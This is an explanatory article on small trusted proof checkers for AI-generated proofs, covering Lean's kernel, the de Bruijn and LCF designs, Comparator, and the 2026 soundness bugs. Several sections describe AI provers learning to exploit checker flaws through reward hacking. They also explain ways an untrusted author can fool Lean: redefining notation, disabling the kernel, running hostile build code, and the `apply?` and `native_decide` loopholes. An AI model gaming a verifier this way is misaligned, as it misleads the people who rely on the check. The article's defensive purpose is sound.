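# Small trusted proof checkers for AI-generated proofs and verified code

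## What is a small trusted proof checker?

A small trusted proof checker is a program, short enough for a person to audit, that decides whether a formal proof follows a fixed set of rules. Mathematicians use such checkers to confirm theorems, and engineers use them to confirm that a compiler or an operating-system kernel does what its designers intended. The checker is usually part of a proof assistant, a larger program in which people write statements and proofs in a formal language. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light are well-known examples. The proof assistant's kernel is the only part that decides whether to accept a proof.

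The idea dates from the late 1960s, and it has become more important since AI systems began writing large numbers of proofs. In February 2026 the cryptographer Bernstein (2026) pointed to textbook proofs that a language model had translated into HOL Light. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, to little notice, and OpenAI had done the same with its solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hardly anyone will read such proofs line by line, so the case for accepting them is that a much shorter program has checked every step.

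### Finding a proof and checking one

An ordinary mathematical proof is prose that skips the steps a trained reader can supply, and other mathematicians referee it. Barendregt and Wiedijk's *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* describes two proofs that strained this system. Twelve specialists refereed Andrew Wiles's corrected proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The classification of the finite simple groups ran to about 10,000 pages and relied on "well-known" results, some of which turned out to be invalid.

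A formal proof spells out every step. It starts from axioms, which the checker accepts without proof, and each further step applies one of a short list of rules. For example, one rule derives "B" from "A" and "A implies B". *What is a formal proof?*, a post by the logician Andrej Bauer on Mathematics and Computation, defines a formal proof as a complete derivation tree, with the theorem at the root and one use of a rule at each branching.

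Finding such a tree can be arbitrarily hard, and no program can determine for every mathematical statement whether a proof exists. But a program can always check whether a candidate proof proves a given statement, because it only has to compare each step with the list of rules. Barendregt and Wiedijk call this the basis of the whole technology.

*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) shows the gap between the two tasks. The project took 4,694 simple algebraic laws, such as x·y = y·x, and determined for every pair whether one implies the other, some 22 million questions. No general method can answer questions of this type. The hardest case took several months to establish and formalise, and its Lean proof is just over 4,000 lines long. More than fifty people contributed, many of them strangers to one another, and some sent in the output of automated tools.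 Lean checked all the proofs in the same way, regardless of who or what had produced them.

The method suits AI because the check does not depend on where a proof came from. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) compares a formal proof to a certificate in cryptography, a record that an untrusted party produces and a simpler program can check. The certificate is equally valid even if the search that produced it was unreliable, wasteful or impossible to follow.

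All this assumes that the checker is sound, meaning that it accepts only what follows from its rules and axioms. A soundness bug is an error that lets it accept something false. One such bug can let the checker accept any statement, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction. A checker that wrongly rejects good proofs is a nuisance, but it does far less harm because it doesn't lead anyone to believe something false.

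The trusted computing base is everything whose failure could make a false claim pass as verified, and it is often larger than the kernel. Bolan and colleagues formalised 10,657 implications and 586,925 refutations in Lean, and programs outside Lean derived the rest of the 22 million answers from general principles, such as that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. A bug in those programs could put a wrong entry in the final table even if the kernel were perfect, so anyone who relies on the full table is also trusting those programs.

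### Storing the proof: the de Bruijn design

The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who built the pioneering proof-checking system Automath in 1968, had an answer to the worry that a proof checker will have bugs like any other program. A proof may run to megabytes, but the checker only has to check that each step obeys a small number of rules, so it can be short enough for a logician to inspect. Anyone who still doubts the result can write their own checker and run it on the same proof. Barendregt and Wiedijk gave the name "de Bruijn criterion" to the requirement that a proof assistant record its proofs fully enough for a small independent program to check them.

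Rocq and Lean follow this design. The user, or an AI system, writes a script of high-level instructions such as "simplify" or "try induction". A large untrusted component, the elaborator, turns the script into a proof object, or proof term. The kernel checks only this object.

A small example shows what the kernel then does. Take the statement

(A → B) → ((B → C) → (A → C)),

where the arrow means "implies" and A, B and C are any propositions. In Lean and Rocq a proof of A → B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof of the whole statement is therefore a function that takes a proof f of A → B, a proof g of B → C and a proof a of A, and returns a proof of C:

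`fun f g a => g (f a)`

*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) sets out the typing rules of Lean. Checking this term requires only three of them: one for functions, one for applying a function to an argument, and one for looking up a variable.

1. The term opens with `fun f` and the goal is an implication. The checker notes that f proves A → B. The remaining goal is (B → C) → (A → C).
2. At `fun g` it notes that g proves B → C. The remaining goal is A → C.
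3. At `fun a` it notes that a proves A. The remaining goal is C.
4. What is left of the term is `g (f a)`, the function g applied to an argument. The checker looks up g and finds B → C. That yields C, as the goal requires, provided the argument proves B.
5. The argument is `f a`. The checker looks up f and finds A → B, which yields B provided that a proves A.
6. It looks up a, finds A, and accepts the term.

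(Lean's own kernel works in a slightly different order. The elaborator writes the type of each variable into the term, and the kernel computes what the whole term proves and compares the result with the statement.)

If the author forgets to apply f and submits `fun f g a => g a`, steps 1 to 3 go through as before. At step 4 the checker finds that g needs a proof of B, looks up a, and finds that it is a proof of A. Nothing makes A and B the same proposition, so the checker rejects the term without using any information about what A, B and C mean.

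Even a procedure this simple leaves room for mistakes. Kernels commonly store each variable as a number that counts outwards to the place that introduced it, so the body of the correct term becomes `#1 (#2 #0)`. These numbers have to shift when an expression moves inside another function or quantifier. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, the documentation of a teaching tool, gives the example of replacing x with another outside variable, z, in "for every y, x = y". A program that doesn't shift the number for z produces the trivially true statement "for every y, y = y" instead of "for every y, z = y".

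### Guarding the type "theorem": the LCF design

Storing every step of a proof takes memory. In 1972 the computer scientist Robin Milner ran his proof assistant, LCF, at Stanford on a machine that could address little more than a megabyte and was shared among dozens of researchers, and the proofs filled its memory. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) describes how Milner solved this problem in the successor system at Edinburgh. The system performed each step, kept the resulting theorem and discarded the step, as a lecturer with a small blackboard erases the earlier parts of a proof.

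In an LCF-style system, the programming language prevents anyone from declaring a theorem without proving it. Milner's group designed a language, ML, in which a programmer can define a data type and hide the means of creating its values. "Theorem" is such a type. Only a few trusted functions, one for each axiom or rule of the logic, can create a value of this type, and the rest of the system has to call them to produce a theorem.

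The example above takes eight calls to these functions. Three calls introduce the assumptions A → B, B → C and A. Two calls to the function for "from A and A → B, conclude B" produce B and then C. Three more turn the assumptions back into the left-hand sides of implications, and the last returns the finished theorem. An author who forgets f and passes B → C and A to the "conclude B" function gets an error instead of a theorem. Even after a successful run, no proof remains to give to anyone else.

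The drawback of this design is that a sceptic has to trust both the kernel that did the work and the programming language that protects the theorem type, or else run the whole development again. HOL Light and Isabelle follow this approach, and Paulson, who created Isabelle, remains its most forceful advocate. In *Why not just use Lean?*, Paulson (2026) points out that Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so nothing later can depend on their contents. He objects to using tens of megabytes "on giant terms that denote nothing".

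Stored proofs also typically leave out steps that are pure calculation, so the checker has to redo them. Barendregt and Wiedijk admit that this somewhat strains the de Bruijn criterion, since the checker must be able to compute, but they think it is justifiable because the basic steps of computation are simple. Bauer goes further, arguing that the files Rocq saves are instructions for rebuilding a proof, and that storing full derivations adds nothing to confidence, whereas a second implementation of the kernel does.

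Günter Rote, a reader of Mathematics and Computation, replied with the example of the project that verified Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The project had exported its primitive steps as a file of roughly 100 megabytes, and replaying the file was reportedly much faster than running the original scripts. Full records of large proofs are evidently practical, and an LCF-style system can produce one by logging the calls to its trusted functions. The choice between the designs is therefore less stark than their advocates suggest.

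The stored version is safer for proofs written by AI, because the recipient gets inert data rather than a program to run. Bauer was writing about people who cooperate, and set aside the adversarial case as needing different rules. An AI system that has learned to get proofs accepted by whatever means work is more like an adversary than a colleague. Bolan and colleagues replayed their Lean proofs through separate checking tools as a precaution, partly because of AI contributions.

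### How small is small?

In *Proof Checking the Proof Checker*, Wiedijk gives the usual argument for keeping kernels short. Production software has around two bugs per thousand lines, and even code for NASA's space missions has around 0.1.

HOL Light is the standard example of a tiny kernel. A commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News put it at about 500 lines in a single file. Freer and Subramanian put Lean's kernel at approximately 8,000 lines of C++. Lean also has an independent checker, nanoda, written in Rust. MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* counted over 1,000 lines in the core file of a Rust checker for Lean, apparently nanoda, and over 5,000 with the modules it imports. Peano Lab's checker, which handles only elementary arithmetic, has 234 lines. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a system for proving that downloaded code is safe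 to run. It reports under 2,700 lines for the checker, the logic and the definition of safety combined.

At Wiedijk's rate for production-quality code, 500 lines would contain one bug and 8,000 lines would contain sixteen; at NASA's rate, the figures are 0.05 and 0.8. These estimates are crude, because most bugs in a kernel would presumably crash it or block a valid proof rather than make it accept an invalid one, and kernels get far more scrutiny than ordinary code. Still, an auditor has to read sixteen times as much code in the longer kernel.

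The difference comes mostly from computation. HOL Light's kernel evaluates almost nothing, so its users build calculations on top of it from primitive steps. The kernels of Lean and Rocq run recursive functions, so they also need code to check that those functions terminate. Carneiro traces Rocq's periodic soundness bugs to the many interacting features of its kernel, and these bugs were one reason Lean's designers wanted a smaller kernel. Lean 4 then added built-in arithmetic on large numbers and other features for speed. At the opposite extreme, Metamath's verifiers do little beyond substituting expressions for variables, so its proofs spell out nearly everything. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on Paulson's blog Machine Logic, attributes the growth of kernels to proof objects, because the systems that keep them are the ones that seem to need everything in the kernel.

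### What a "yes" depends on

When a checker accepts a proof, five things have to be in order before anyone can rely on the result.

- The kernel. Its rules have to be consistent and its code has to apply them correctly, and sometimes the code does not, as with the bug that Lean (2026) repaired in July.
- The statement. The kernel compares a proof with a formal statement and has no access to what the author meant by it. Bolan and colleagues note that human review is the only check on this.
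- The axioms. Most mathematics in Lean rests on three standard ones, and a command lists those that a given theorem uses. An author can add others. Rute (2025), advising people who bring AI-written proofs to the Lean forum, reckoned that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.
- The translation to running code. A compiler turns the checker, and any verified program, into machine instructions, and both may call library routines that nobody has proved correct. In September 2026 the security firm behind Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) got Lean to display a nonsensical short proof as checked. The fault lay in a low-level function for cutting up strings, outside the kernel.
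- The machine. Processors and memory make errors too. In 1994 Intel's Pentium chip turned out to give wrong answers to certain divisions, and a checker running on faulty hardware can go wrong with every line of its code correct.

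## How does Lean accept a proof written by an AI system?

In May 2025 Deming Xu, a user of Lean's discussion forum, tested DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model for writing Lean proofs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released. In one test, Xu asked the model to formalise and prove that "A implies B" holds exactly when "not A, or B" does. Xu posted the answer in the thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025). It is a sound proof of an easy fact, and is short enough to follow from its text to the result of Lean's check.

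### From source text to the environment

The model wrote the statement as `(A → B) ↔ (¬A ∨ B)`, where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or", and added a script of about a dozen instructions. Lean's parser turns this text into a tree that represents a theorem with a name, a statement and a script. The parser looks up symbols such as ∨ in a table of notation, which any file can extend.

The elaborator then supplies what the text leaves out. It works out that A and B are propositions, finds the library definition behind each symbol, and runs the script. Each instruction, or tactic, is a small program that builds part of the proof. To get from right to left, for example, the model's script assumes ¬A ∨ B, assumes A, and splits into two cases. If ¬A holds, it contradicts A, and anything follows. If B holds, there is nothing left to prove. From these instructions the elaborator builds a proof term which,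 tidied up, reads:

`fun h hA => Or.elim h (fun hnA => False.elim (hnA hA)) (fun hB => hB)`

If the kernel verifies that this term proves the statement, it adds the theorem to the environment, the table of definitions, axioms and theorems that later proofs may use. Two blue ticks appear beside the theorem in the editor.

### What the kernel has to compute

Even this small proof needs more than the three typing rules of the earlier example. In the first case, the term applies `hnA` to `hA`. `hnA` proves ¬A, which Lean defines as A → False. The kernel has to expand this definition to get an implication before it can use the typing rule for function application.

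Lean's kernel treats two expressions as interchangeable if they compute to the same thing, which is called definitional equality. For instance, it accepts "2 + 2 = 4" only because both sides compute to the same number. To check this, it expands definitions, substitutes arguments into functions and runs recursive functions. Doing this naively would be far too slow, so the kernel takes shortcuts, such as storing which expressions it has already found equal. These shortcuts can cause errors. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* preserves a case in which two different expressions happened to share a hash, the short number used to look them up, and a comparison succeeded that should have failed.

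Lean defines ∨ as an inductive type, which comes with a complete list of the ways to construct its members. A proof of A ∨ B is constructed from either a proof of A or a proof of B. The kernel uses this list to generate a recursor, the rule for using such a proof. By this rule, a conclusion follows from A ∨ B if it follows from A and also from B. The model's split into cases relies on this rule. The natural numbers are also an inductive type, constructed from zero by repeatedly adding one, and their recursor is the principle of induction.

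Authors can declare their own inductive types. Each declaration in effect adds rules to the logic, so the kernel has to reject those that would allow a contradiction. Suppose someone declares a proposition called Bad, and the only way to prove Bad is to supply a proof that Bad is false. Any proof of Bad would then contain a proof that Bad is false, which is a contradiction, so Bad must be false. But this argument is itself a proof that Bad is false, so it can be used to prove Bad. The kernel prevents this by rejecting any type whose constructor takes a function with the new type among its inputs.

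The check gets complicated when the new type appears inside another type, as in a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists several fixes to this part of the kernel, and its *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), published eleven days later, adds another.

Types also have types. The number 3 has the type `Nat`, and `Nat` has the type `Type`. If `Type` were its own type, a paradox related to Russell's would make every statement provable. Lean therefore arranges types in universe levels, and each level belongs to the next one up. A general definition can use a variable for its level, so the kernel must be able to compare formulas such as max(u, v + 1) and tell whether they always give the same level.

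Lean defines a natural number as zero with "add one" applied some number of times, so adding a million by the definition takes a million steps. The kernel instead stores numbers in binary and calls ordinary arithmetic routines. Users have to trust that these routines always agree with the definition.

HOL Light's kernel is much shorter. It has no universe levels, and it treats two formulas as the same only if they match symbol for symbol, apart from the names of bound variables. Lean's design lets mathematicians define elaborate structures directly, but a mistake in a cache, a level comparison or a multiplication routine can let a false theorem through.

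### What the proof assumes

A proof can pass the kernel and still be incomplete. People writing long proofs often mark gaps to fill later with the word `sorry`, which Lean accepts as a proof of anything. `sorry` invokes an axiom, `sorryAx`, and Lean normally prints a warning at the gap. But the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that a theorem that relies on an unfinished lemma still gets blue ticks. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or indirectly.

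For the DeepSeek model's theorem the list contains Lean's three standard axioms. The left-to-right half of the proof assumes that A is either true or false, and Lean derives this principle from all three:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when a definition groups related objects together, related objects become equal. This is how 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction.
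- `Classical.choice`: any type known to have a member yields one, even if nobody can say which.

Most mathematicians use all three without comment. Any other entry needs an explanation. It may be an axiom that the author added, an axiom introduced by the `native_decide` tactic, or `sorryAx`.

Some proofs are mostly calculation, such as testing every case up to ten million. Lean's kernel can run such a test, but slowly. For speed, `native_decide` compiles the test into machine code, runs it, and adds an axiom stating that the answer was yes. Anyone who accepts the theorem then also trusts Lean's compiler and every fast hand-written routine that Lean's libraries substitute for a definition. In *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025), forum user Niels Voss counts hundreds of these substitutions and thinks it very unlikely that all are correct.

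Trail of Bits' bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relied on a disagreement between a string function's logical definition and its compiled version. For a one-byte piece of a text at an extremely distant position, the definition returns the empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. It was therefore possible to prove by ordinary evaluation that the piece was empty, and with `native_decide` that it was not. The blue ticks appeared, but `#print axioms` showed a fourth axiom. Lean's developers fixed the memory-safety fault about three hours after the report and the disagreement within five days.

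Since Lean 4.29.0, each such calculation has had its own axiom; earlier versions used a single axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`, for all of them. Checkers outside Lean can't confirm these proofs because they don't have access to the compiler. AI systems use the tactic quite often. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, the pseudonymous developer GasStationManager (2025) found it in 11 published solutions by another AI prover, Kimina. The one GasStationManager examined only counted the members of a small set.

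### Why "no errors" is weak evidence

The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest authors, who may make mistakes, from malicious ones, who try to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. This classification doesn't depend on motive. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model each time the checker accepts a proof. A model that finds a flaw in the checker by chance among millions of attempts will learn to use it again.

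Lean lets such a model change what notation means. In Rute's example, one line of a file redefines + on the natural numbers to mean multiplication, and the next line proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The proof is valid because 1 × 0 = 0. It passes the build and `#print axioms`, and when a user prints the theorem, Lean displays 1 + 0 = 0.

An author can also write new tactics and notation in the same file as the proof, and Lean runs them while it checks the file. This code can do whatever the user's account can do. Voss points out that a file could install a virus that alters Lean to accept certain proofs, perhaps under the pretence of repairing the installation. Opening the file in an editor can be enough to run this code. Less drastic tricks include turning off the kernel with a debugging option, inserting an unchecked theorem into the environment, and redefining the word `theorem` so that it does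 nothing. The proof's author can therefore change the program that reports "no errors".

### The DeepSeek-Prover episode

Invalid proofs can also get through without any custom code. At the end of April 2025, DeepSeek reported that its new model had solved a record 49 problems in PutnamBench, a set of formalised problems from an undergraduate competition. A day later, Wang Jingting pointed out in Jiang's thread that both sample proofs in the paper's appendix used a tactic called `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing else of substance. Other users re-ran the published proofs and found another bad one in the collection for miniF2F, a benchmark of school competition problems.

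Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced the cause in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek had used:

1. `apply?` searches the library for a lemma that would finish the proof. When it found none, it filled the gap with a special kind of `sorry`, which Lean reserves for places where it has already reported an error. In this case it had reported none.
2. The proof also contained an expression at a universe level that the theorem's statement did not allow, and Lean generated an error about it.
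3. Lean hides any message that mentions the special `sorry`, on the assumption that the user has already seen the underlying problem. The universe error mentioned it, so Lean hid that error too.
4. The hidden error still stopped elaboration, so the theorem never reached the kernel or the environment.

The editor showed no errors or warnings, and the build succeeded. lean4checker, which replays the contents of the environment through the kernel, also found nothing wrong, because the theorem wasn't in the environment. The kernel had accepted nothing false, and no later proof could have used the missing theorem, so this was not a soundness bug. Running `#print axioms` on the theorem would have exposed the problem by reporting that no such theorem existed.

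According to Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, DeepSeek had apparently relied on a tool that sends text to Lean and collects the messages. Rute counted at least three affected proofs, one in miniF2F and two PutnamBench solutions by a smaller version of the model, and expected the miniF2F score to drop by less than a percentage point. An unrelated change had already closed the original loophole in later versions of Lean. Zhu found a variant that still worked in the then-current version, and the developers fixed it within days.

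People worried more about the effect on training than the effect on the score. GasStationManager argued that any flaw in a checker will eventually turn up in training, and proposed planting "canaries", statements known to be false, among the training problems. If the checker accepted a proof of a canary, developers would know it was faulty. But if they then discard the models they catch, they may be selecting for models that avoid canaries. Rute doubted that models would attempt obviously false statements, and put more hope in shrinking the code that a cheat could attack. The two proposals are compatible, but a small checker better protects someone who receives a finished proof and had no part in the training.

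Two unofficial tools already did much of what was needed by comparing a submission with a reference file. Rob Lewis had written one to grade students' homework. When run on a cut-down version of the bad proof in Lean 4.9.0, it reported that the submission did not contain the required theorem. The other was GasStationManager's SafeVerify. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, it takes a target file with `sorry` in place of proofs and a submission that should fill them in. It replays the submission through the kernel, as lean4checker does, and checks that the theorems match the target and use only the three standard axioms. Mario Carneiro, who wrote Lean4Lean, noticed from SafeVerify's description that it trusted any other files the submission imported, so an attacker could hide anything in them.

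### Lean's procedure for untrusted proofs

The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, built an official tool called Comparator on the same principle. The Lean Language Reference recommends it for high-risk cases such as prize competitions and "unaligned AI". Lewis's grading tool now uses it too (Reservoir, *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder*), and Lean's leaderboard for AI systems accepts only solutions that pass it. Reservoir's *Comparator* describes the tool's stages, as does its developer, Henrik Böving, in *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025).

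1. **A trusted challenge file.** The person who wants the proof writes the theorem's statement, with `sorry` as its proof, and lists the permitted axioms. This stops the author of the proof from choosing what counts as success. The recipient should not compile the submission beforehand, since it could alter the challenge file.
2. **A sandboxed build.** Comparator compiles the submission inside a sandbox, which lets the code write to little more than the project's build folder. Hostile code therefore can't tamper with Lean or with the checking tools.
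3. **Export to inert text.** Lean's compiled files contain memory addresses that Lean follows blindly, so a malformed file could take over the program that loads it. A separate program, also in a sandbox, converts the compiled file to plain text. If an attacker takes over the converter, the most it can do is send bad text to the next stage.
4. **Comparison of the statements.** The theorem in the submission has to match the challenge symbol for symbol, and so does every definition that the statement uses, directly or indirectly. The false "1 + 0 = 0" fails here, because the + in the submission refers to multiplication. So does a proof like DeepSeek's, because there is no theorem to compare.
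5. **An axiom check.** Comparator searches the exported proof for axioms that are not on the list. This catches `sorry`, invented axioms and `native_decide`.
6. **Replay.** Lean's kernel checks the exported proof afresh, which catches theorems that the author slipped into the environment unchecked. The user can add nanoda as a second checker, and a false proof then has to get past both.

Böving says the logic of the last three stages takes 176 lines. Separating the processes has already protected Comparator from one kernel bug, described in Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), which required hostile code to run alongside the kernel. But the bug that Lean fixed six days later also affected Comparator.

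The procedure also assumes that the sandbox is secure and that the challenge is stated correctly. Some challenges leave a blank in the statement, for example "the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to ___", where the intended answer is "true" or "false". A submission can fill the blank with "the Riemann hypothesis", prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself, and pass every stage. According to Comparator's documentation, anything that fills a blank therefore needs an additional check, possibly by a person.

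*Checking large AI generated projects* (Rute, 2025) suggests that, for large AI projects that began without a challenge file, the main theorem and its definitions be extracted into a short template for a person to inspect. Böving warned against leaving this extraction to a program, because the challenge is the only file that Comparator has to trust completely. A LessWrong post, *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, offers a bet that within a year a flawed AI-generated proof of some significant claim will pass Comparator and experts examining it will miss the flaw for at least 48 hours.

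Speed is a more common limitation. In October 2025 Böving found that Comparator took 20 seconds on one processor core to check a proof about one of Paul Erdős's problems. That is fast enough for a final check but too slow for training, where expensive chips sit idle while the checker runs. Böving declined to add a faster, less strict mode, so that "it passed Comparator" would have only one meaning. Developers therefore use quicker tools for bulk checking. Axiom Math, for example, says that its *verify_proof* tool assumes the Lean environment behaves correctly, and refers users with untrusted code to slower alternatives. The strictest check thus tends to come after training, even though a model learns during training whether cheating is rewarded.

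Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows what the full procedure adds for a very large proof. According to *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a team of Claude agents wrote 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines of Lean over eleven days in August 2026. Humans wrote only the one-line statement of the goal. To save time, the platform that coordinated the agents checked each theorem separately and took the theorems cited in its proof as given.

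When the platform marked the final theorem "Proved", an agent told the team that this was not yet the acceptance test. Two theorems that cite each other can both pass when checked separately, even though neither has a proof. The recheck recompiled everything from source, matched each proof to its statement, looked for axioms beyond the standard three and the declared citations, and checked that no citations were circular. The finished proof passed both Comparator and nanoda. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the comparison also confirmed that the theorem's statement matches the one people had written in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, before the project began.

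## How often have proof kernels accepted false proofs?

Most of the major proof assistants have accepted a false proof at some point, but this was rare before 2026. Rocq, which has the fullest public record, averaged about one soundness bug a year, and no mathematicians are known to have had to withdraw a theorem because of one. Then people began using AI systems to search for such bugs. Between 22 July and 21 August 2026, Lean's developers released fixes for five bugs, each of which made it possible to prove any statement, including false ones.

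People usually demonstrate a soundness bug with a "proof of False", a proposition from which every other statement follows.

### The record before AI-driven searching

Rocq's developers keep a list of critical bugs alongside its source code. Each entry records the faulty part of the system, the affected versions, who found the bug, and how likely a user was to run into it by accident. The researchers who proved a version of Rocq's checker correct in 2020 reported an average of one critical bug a year. They considered the underlying theory very reliable and attributed the bugs to the code, which depends on many unwritten assumptions that a later change can break.

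One entry concerns a fast evaluator that Rocq uses for calculations inside proofs. If a type had more than 256 constructors, which few people write, the evaluator could confuse two of them. A user could then prove that two different things were equal, and use that to prove False.

Another bug, from 2013, was in the rules themselves. Rocq accepts a recursive function only if each recursive call works on a smaller piece of the input, because a "proof" that calls itself forever could prove anything. The test for "smaller" was inconsistent with propositional extensionality, the axiom that propositions which imply each other are equal. Many users had thought this axiom was safe to add. With it, an author could convert a piece of the input back into something of the original type, and Rocq still counted the result as smaller. The developers tightened the test.

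In the HOL family, false proofs came from definitions that should have been rejected. An early version of HOL let a user define a constant c to mean "the type α has exactly one member", where α stands for any type. The type of c did not mention α, so HOL could prove c true by taking α to be a one-member type and false by taking α to be the natural numbers. HOL now requires every type variable in a definition to appear in the type of the constant.

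Isabelle's check for circular definitions once missed circles that passed through a type. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed in 2015 that a user could define a type T with one member if c is true and two if c is false, and then define c as "T has more than one member". If c is true, T has one member, so c is false. If c is false, T has two members, so c is true. Paulson concedes on Machine Logic that Isabelle has had more soundness bugs than HOL Light or HOL4, though still only a few.

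PVS, a proof assistant from the research institute SRI, has no small kernel. Its proofs depend on the correctness of large automatic procedures for arithmetic and other theories, and users have repeatedly reported soundness bugs in PVS.

Lean 4 had a soundness bug in its built-in arithmetic in 2022. In October 2023, users of Lean's forum discussed another, which came from running compiled code during a proof. In logic, a function always returns the same result for the same input, but a program that requests random bytes from the computer can return different results. A developer fixed this by hiding the definition of the object that represents the outside world, so proofs could no longer construct one and make the request. Carneiro found and fixed another soundness bug while trying to prove parts of Lean's kernel correct.

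Such bugs can survive for years because developers test a kernel mostly on large libraries of correct proofs, which a faulty kernel also accepts. The bugs did little harm because people trying to prove true theorems rarely write the odd expressions that trigger them, and their proofs normally still pass after the fix.

Unchecked mathematics has fared worse. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. By mid-November, three had been retracted, all because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

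### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep applying one rule: halve the number if it is even, or multiply it by three and add one if it is odd. Extensive computer searches have found no exception.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist who had helped build a machine-verified version of HOL Light, published a Lean proof that the conjecture is false. He had produced it with AI assistance, and it contained no `sorry`. Both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug as issue 14576.

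*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), traces the fault to nested inductive types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. For these types, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, in effect a copy of "list" that holds only trees. It then checks the tree type and the copy together as ordinary inductive types.

Some containers take an extra parameter that none of their constructors mention. For example, a list type could have a label that appears in the name of the type but is not stored in any list. When the kernel generated the special copy of such a container, it dropped the label because the copy didn't need it. The type checker ran only on what was left, so it would miss a meaningless expression used as the label. That expression remained in the original declaration, and a later step could use it to derive False.

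Lean's elaborator does check the label, so nobody would have hit the bug by writing ordinary Lean. Kumar's file bypassed the elaborator, using custom code to send the declaration straight to the kernel. Comparator gave no protection because it replays proofs through the same kernel. `#print axioms` would not have revealed the problem either, since the bug allowed a proof of False that used no axioms.

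Nanoda did check the label, but the old version that accepted the proof had an unrelated bug in how it handled projections, which are expressions that read one field out of a structure. It did not verify that a projection named the right structure. The meaningless expression in the Collatz file was a projection that named the wrong one, so Lean's kernel skipped it and the old nanoda accepted it.

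Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it, about a week before Gopinathan's report, so a current copy of nanoda would have rejected Kumar's proof. Carneiro's checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had ported that part of the code from it. The effort to prove lean4lean correct had not yet reached inductive types, and de Moura expects that it would have exposed the bug there.

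Two unrelated bugs in two programs came to light within about a week, and one file exploited both. The timing looks suspicious. Kumar believes it was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had read the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean at the Lean FRO, suggests a common cause, the recent availability of models strong enough to find the Lean bug.

De Moura's account does not settle whether the model had read the report or found both bugs without help. If it had read the report, it combined one new bug with a published one, and anyone who had kept nanoda up to date was safe. If it found both bugs itself, a capable model can search for an expression that several checkers wrongly accept, and updating is less of a defence.

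The developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report, and a patched version of Lean came out the same day. They also added the case to a public collection of tests for Lean checkers. Lean's page for the case, *Test "nested-unused-param"*, lists 19 programs, 15 of which reject the bad declaration. Lean 4.28.0, a version from early 2026, and a program called parse-only both accept it. Of the other two, one crashes and one returns no verdict.

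### The other faults of summer 2026

The Collatz bug was the second of five faults that Lean's developers fixed within about a month that summer. That rate is much higher than Rocq's one bug a year, which suggests that the earlier records depended on how hard people had looked as well as how many bugs there were. The table lists all five, along with a precaution against errors in GMP, the library Lean uses for arithmetic on large numbers.

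| Issue or fix | Release with the fix | Found by | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14484 | 22 July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Implementation |
| 14576 (Collatz) | 28 July | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Implementation |
| 14806 | 21 August | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Implementation |
| 14807 | 21 August | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Implementation |
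| 14838 | 21 August | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Runtime |
| 14833 (GMP) | 21 August | No one credited | Runtime |

An error of theory is one where the rules themselves allow a contradiction, so even a checker that follows them perfectly would accept a false proof. Rocq's clash with propositional extensionality and the faulty definition rules in HOL and Isabelle were errors of this kind. An error of implementation is one where the rules are sound but the kernel's code does not follow them. A runtime error is in the underlying software that manages memory or does arithmetic while the kernel runs.

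The Lean faults were all errors in the code rather than in the theory. De Moura says so of the Collatz bug, and the other fixes also made the code do what the rules already required. However, there is less assurance that the theory is consistent for inductive types than for the rest of Lean, because Carneiro's machine-checked proof of consistency did not yet cover them.

**Leftover variables (14484).** Lean lets an author mark a definition as opaque, which means the kernel checks its value once and never expands it afterwards. According to the Lean Language Reference, the kernel failed to check this value for free variables, which are variables that nothing in the expression introduces. In a proof, a free variable amounts to an assumption the author has never justified. The Lean Language Reference judged that this bug gave attackers nothing new, because hostile code running alongside the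 kernel already had cruder ways to get false proofs accepted.

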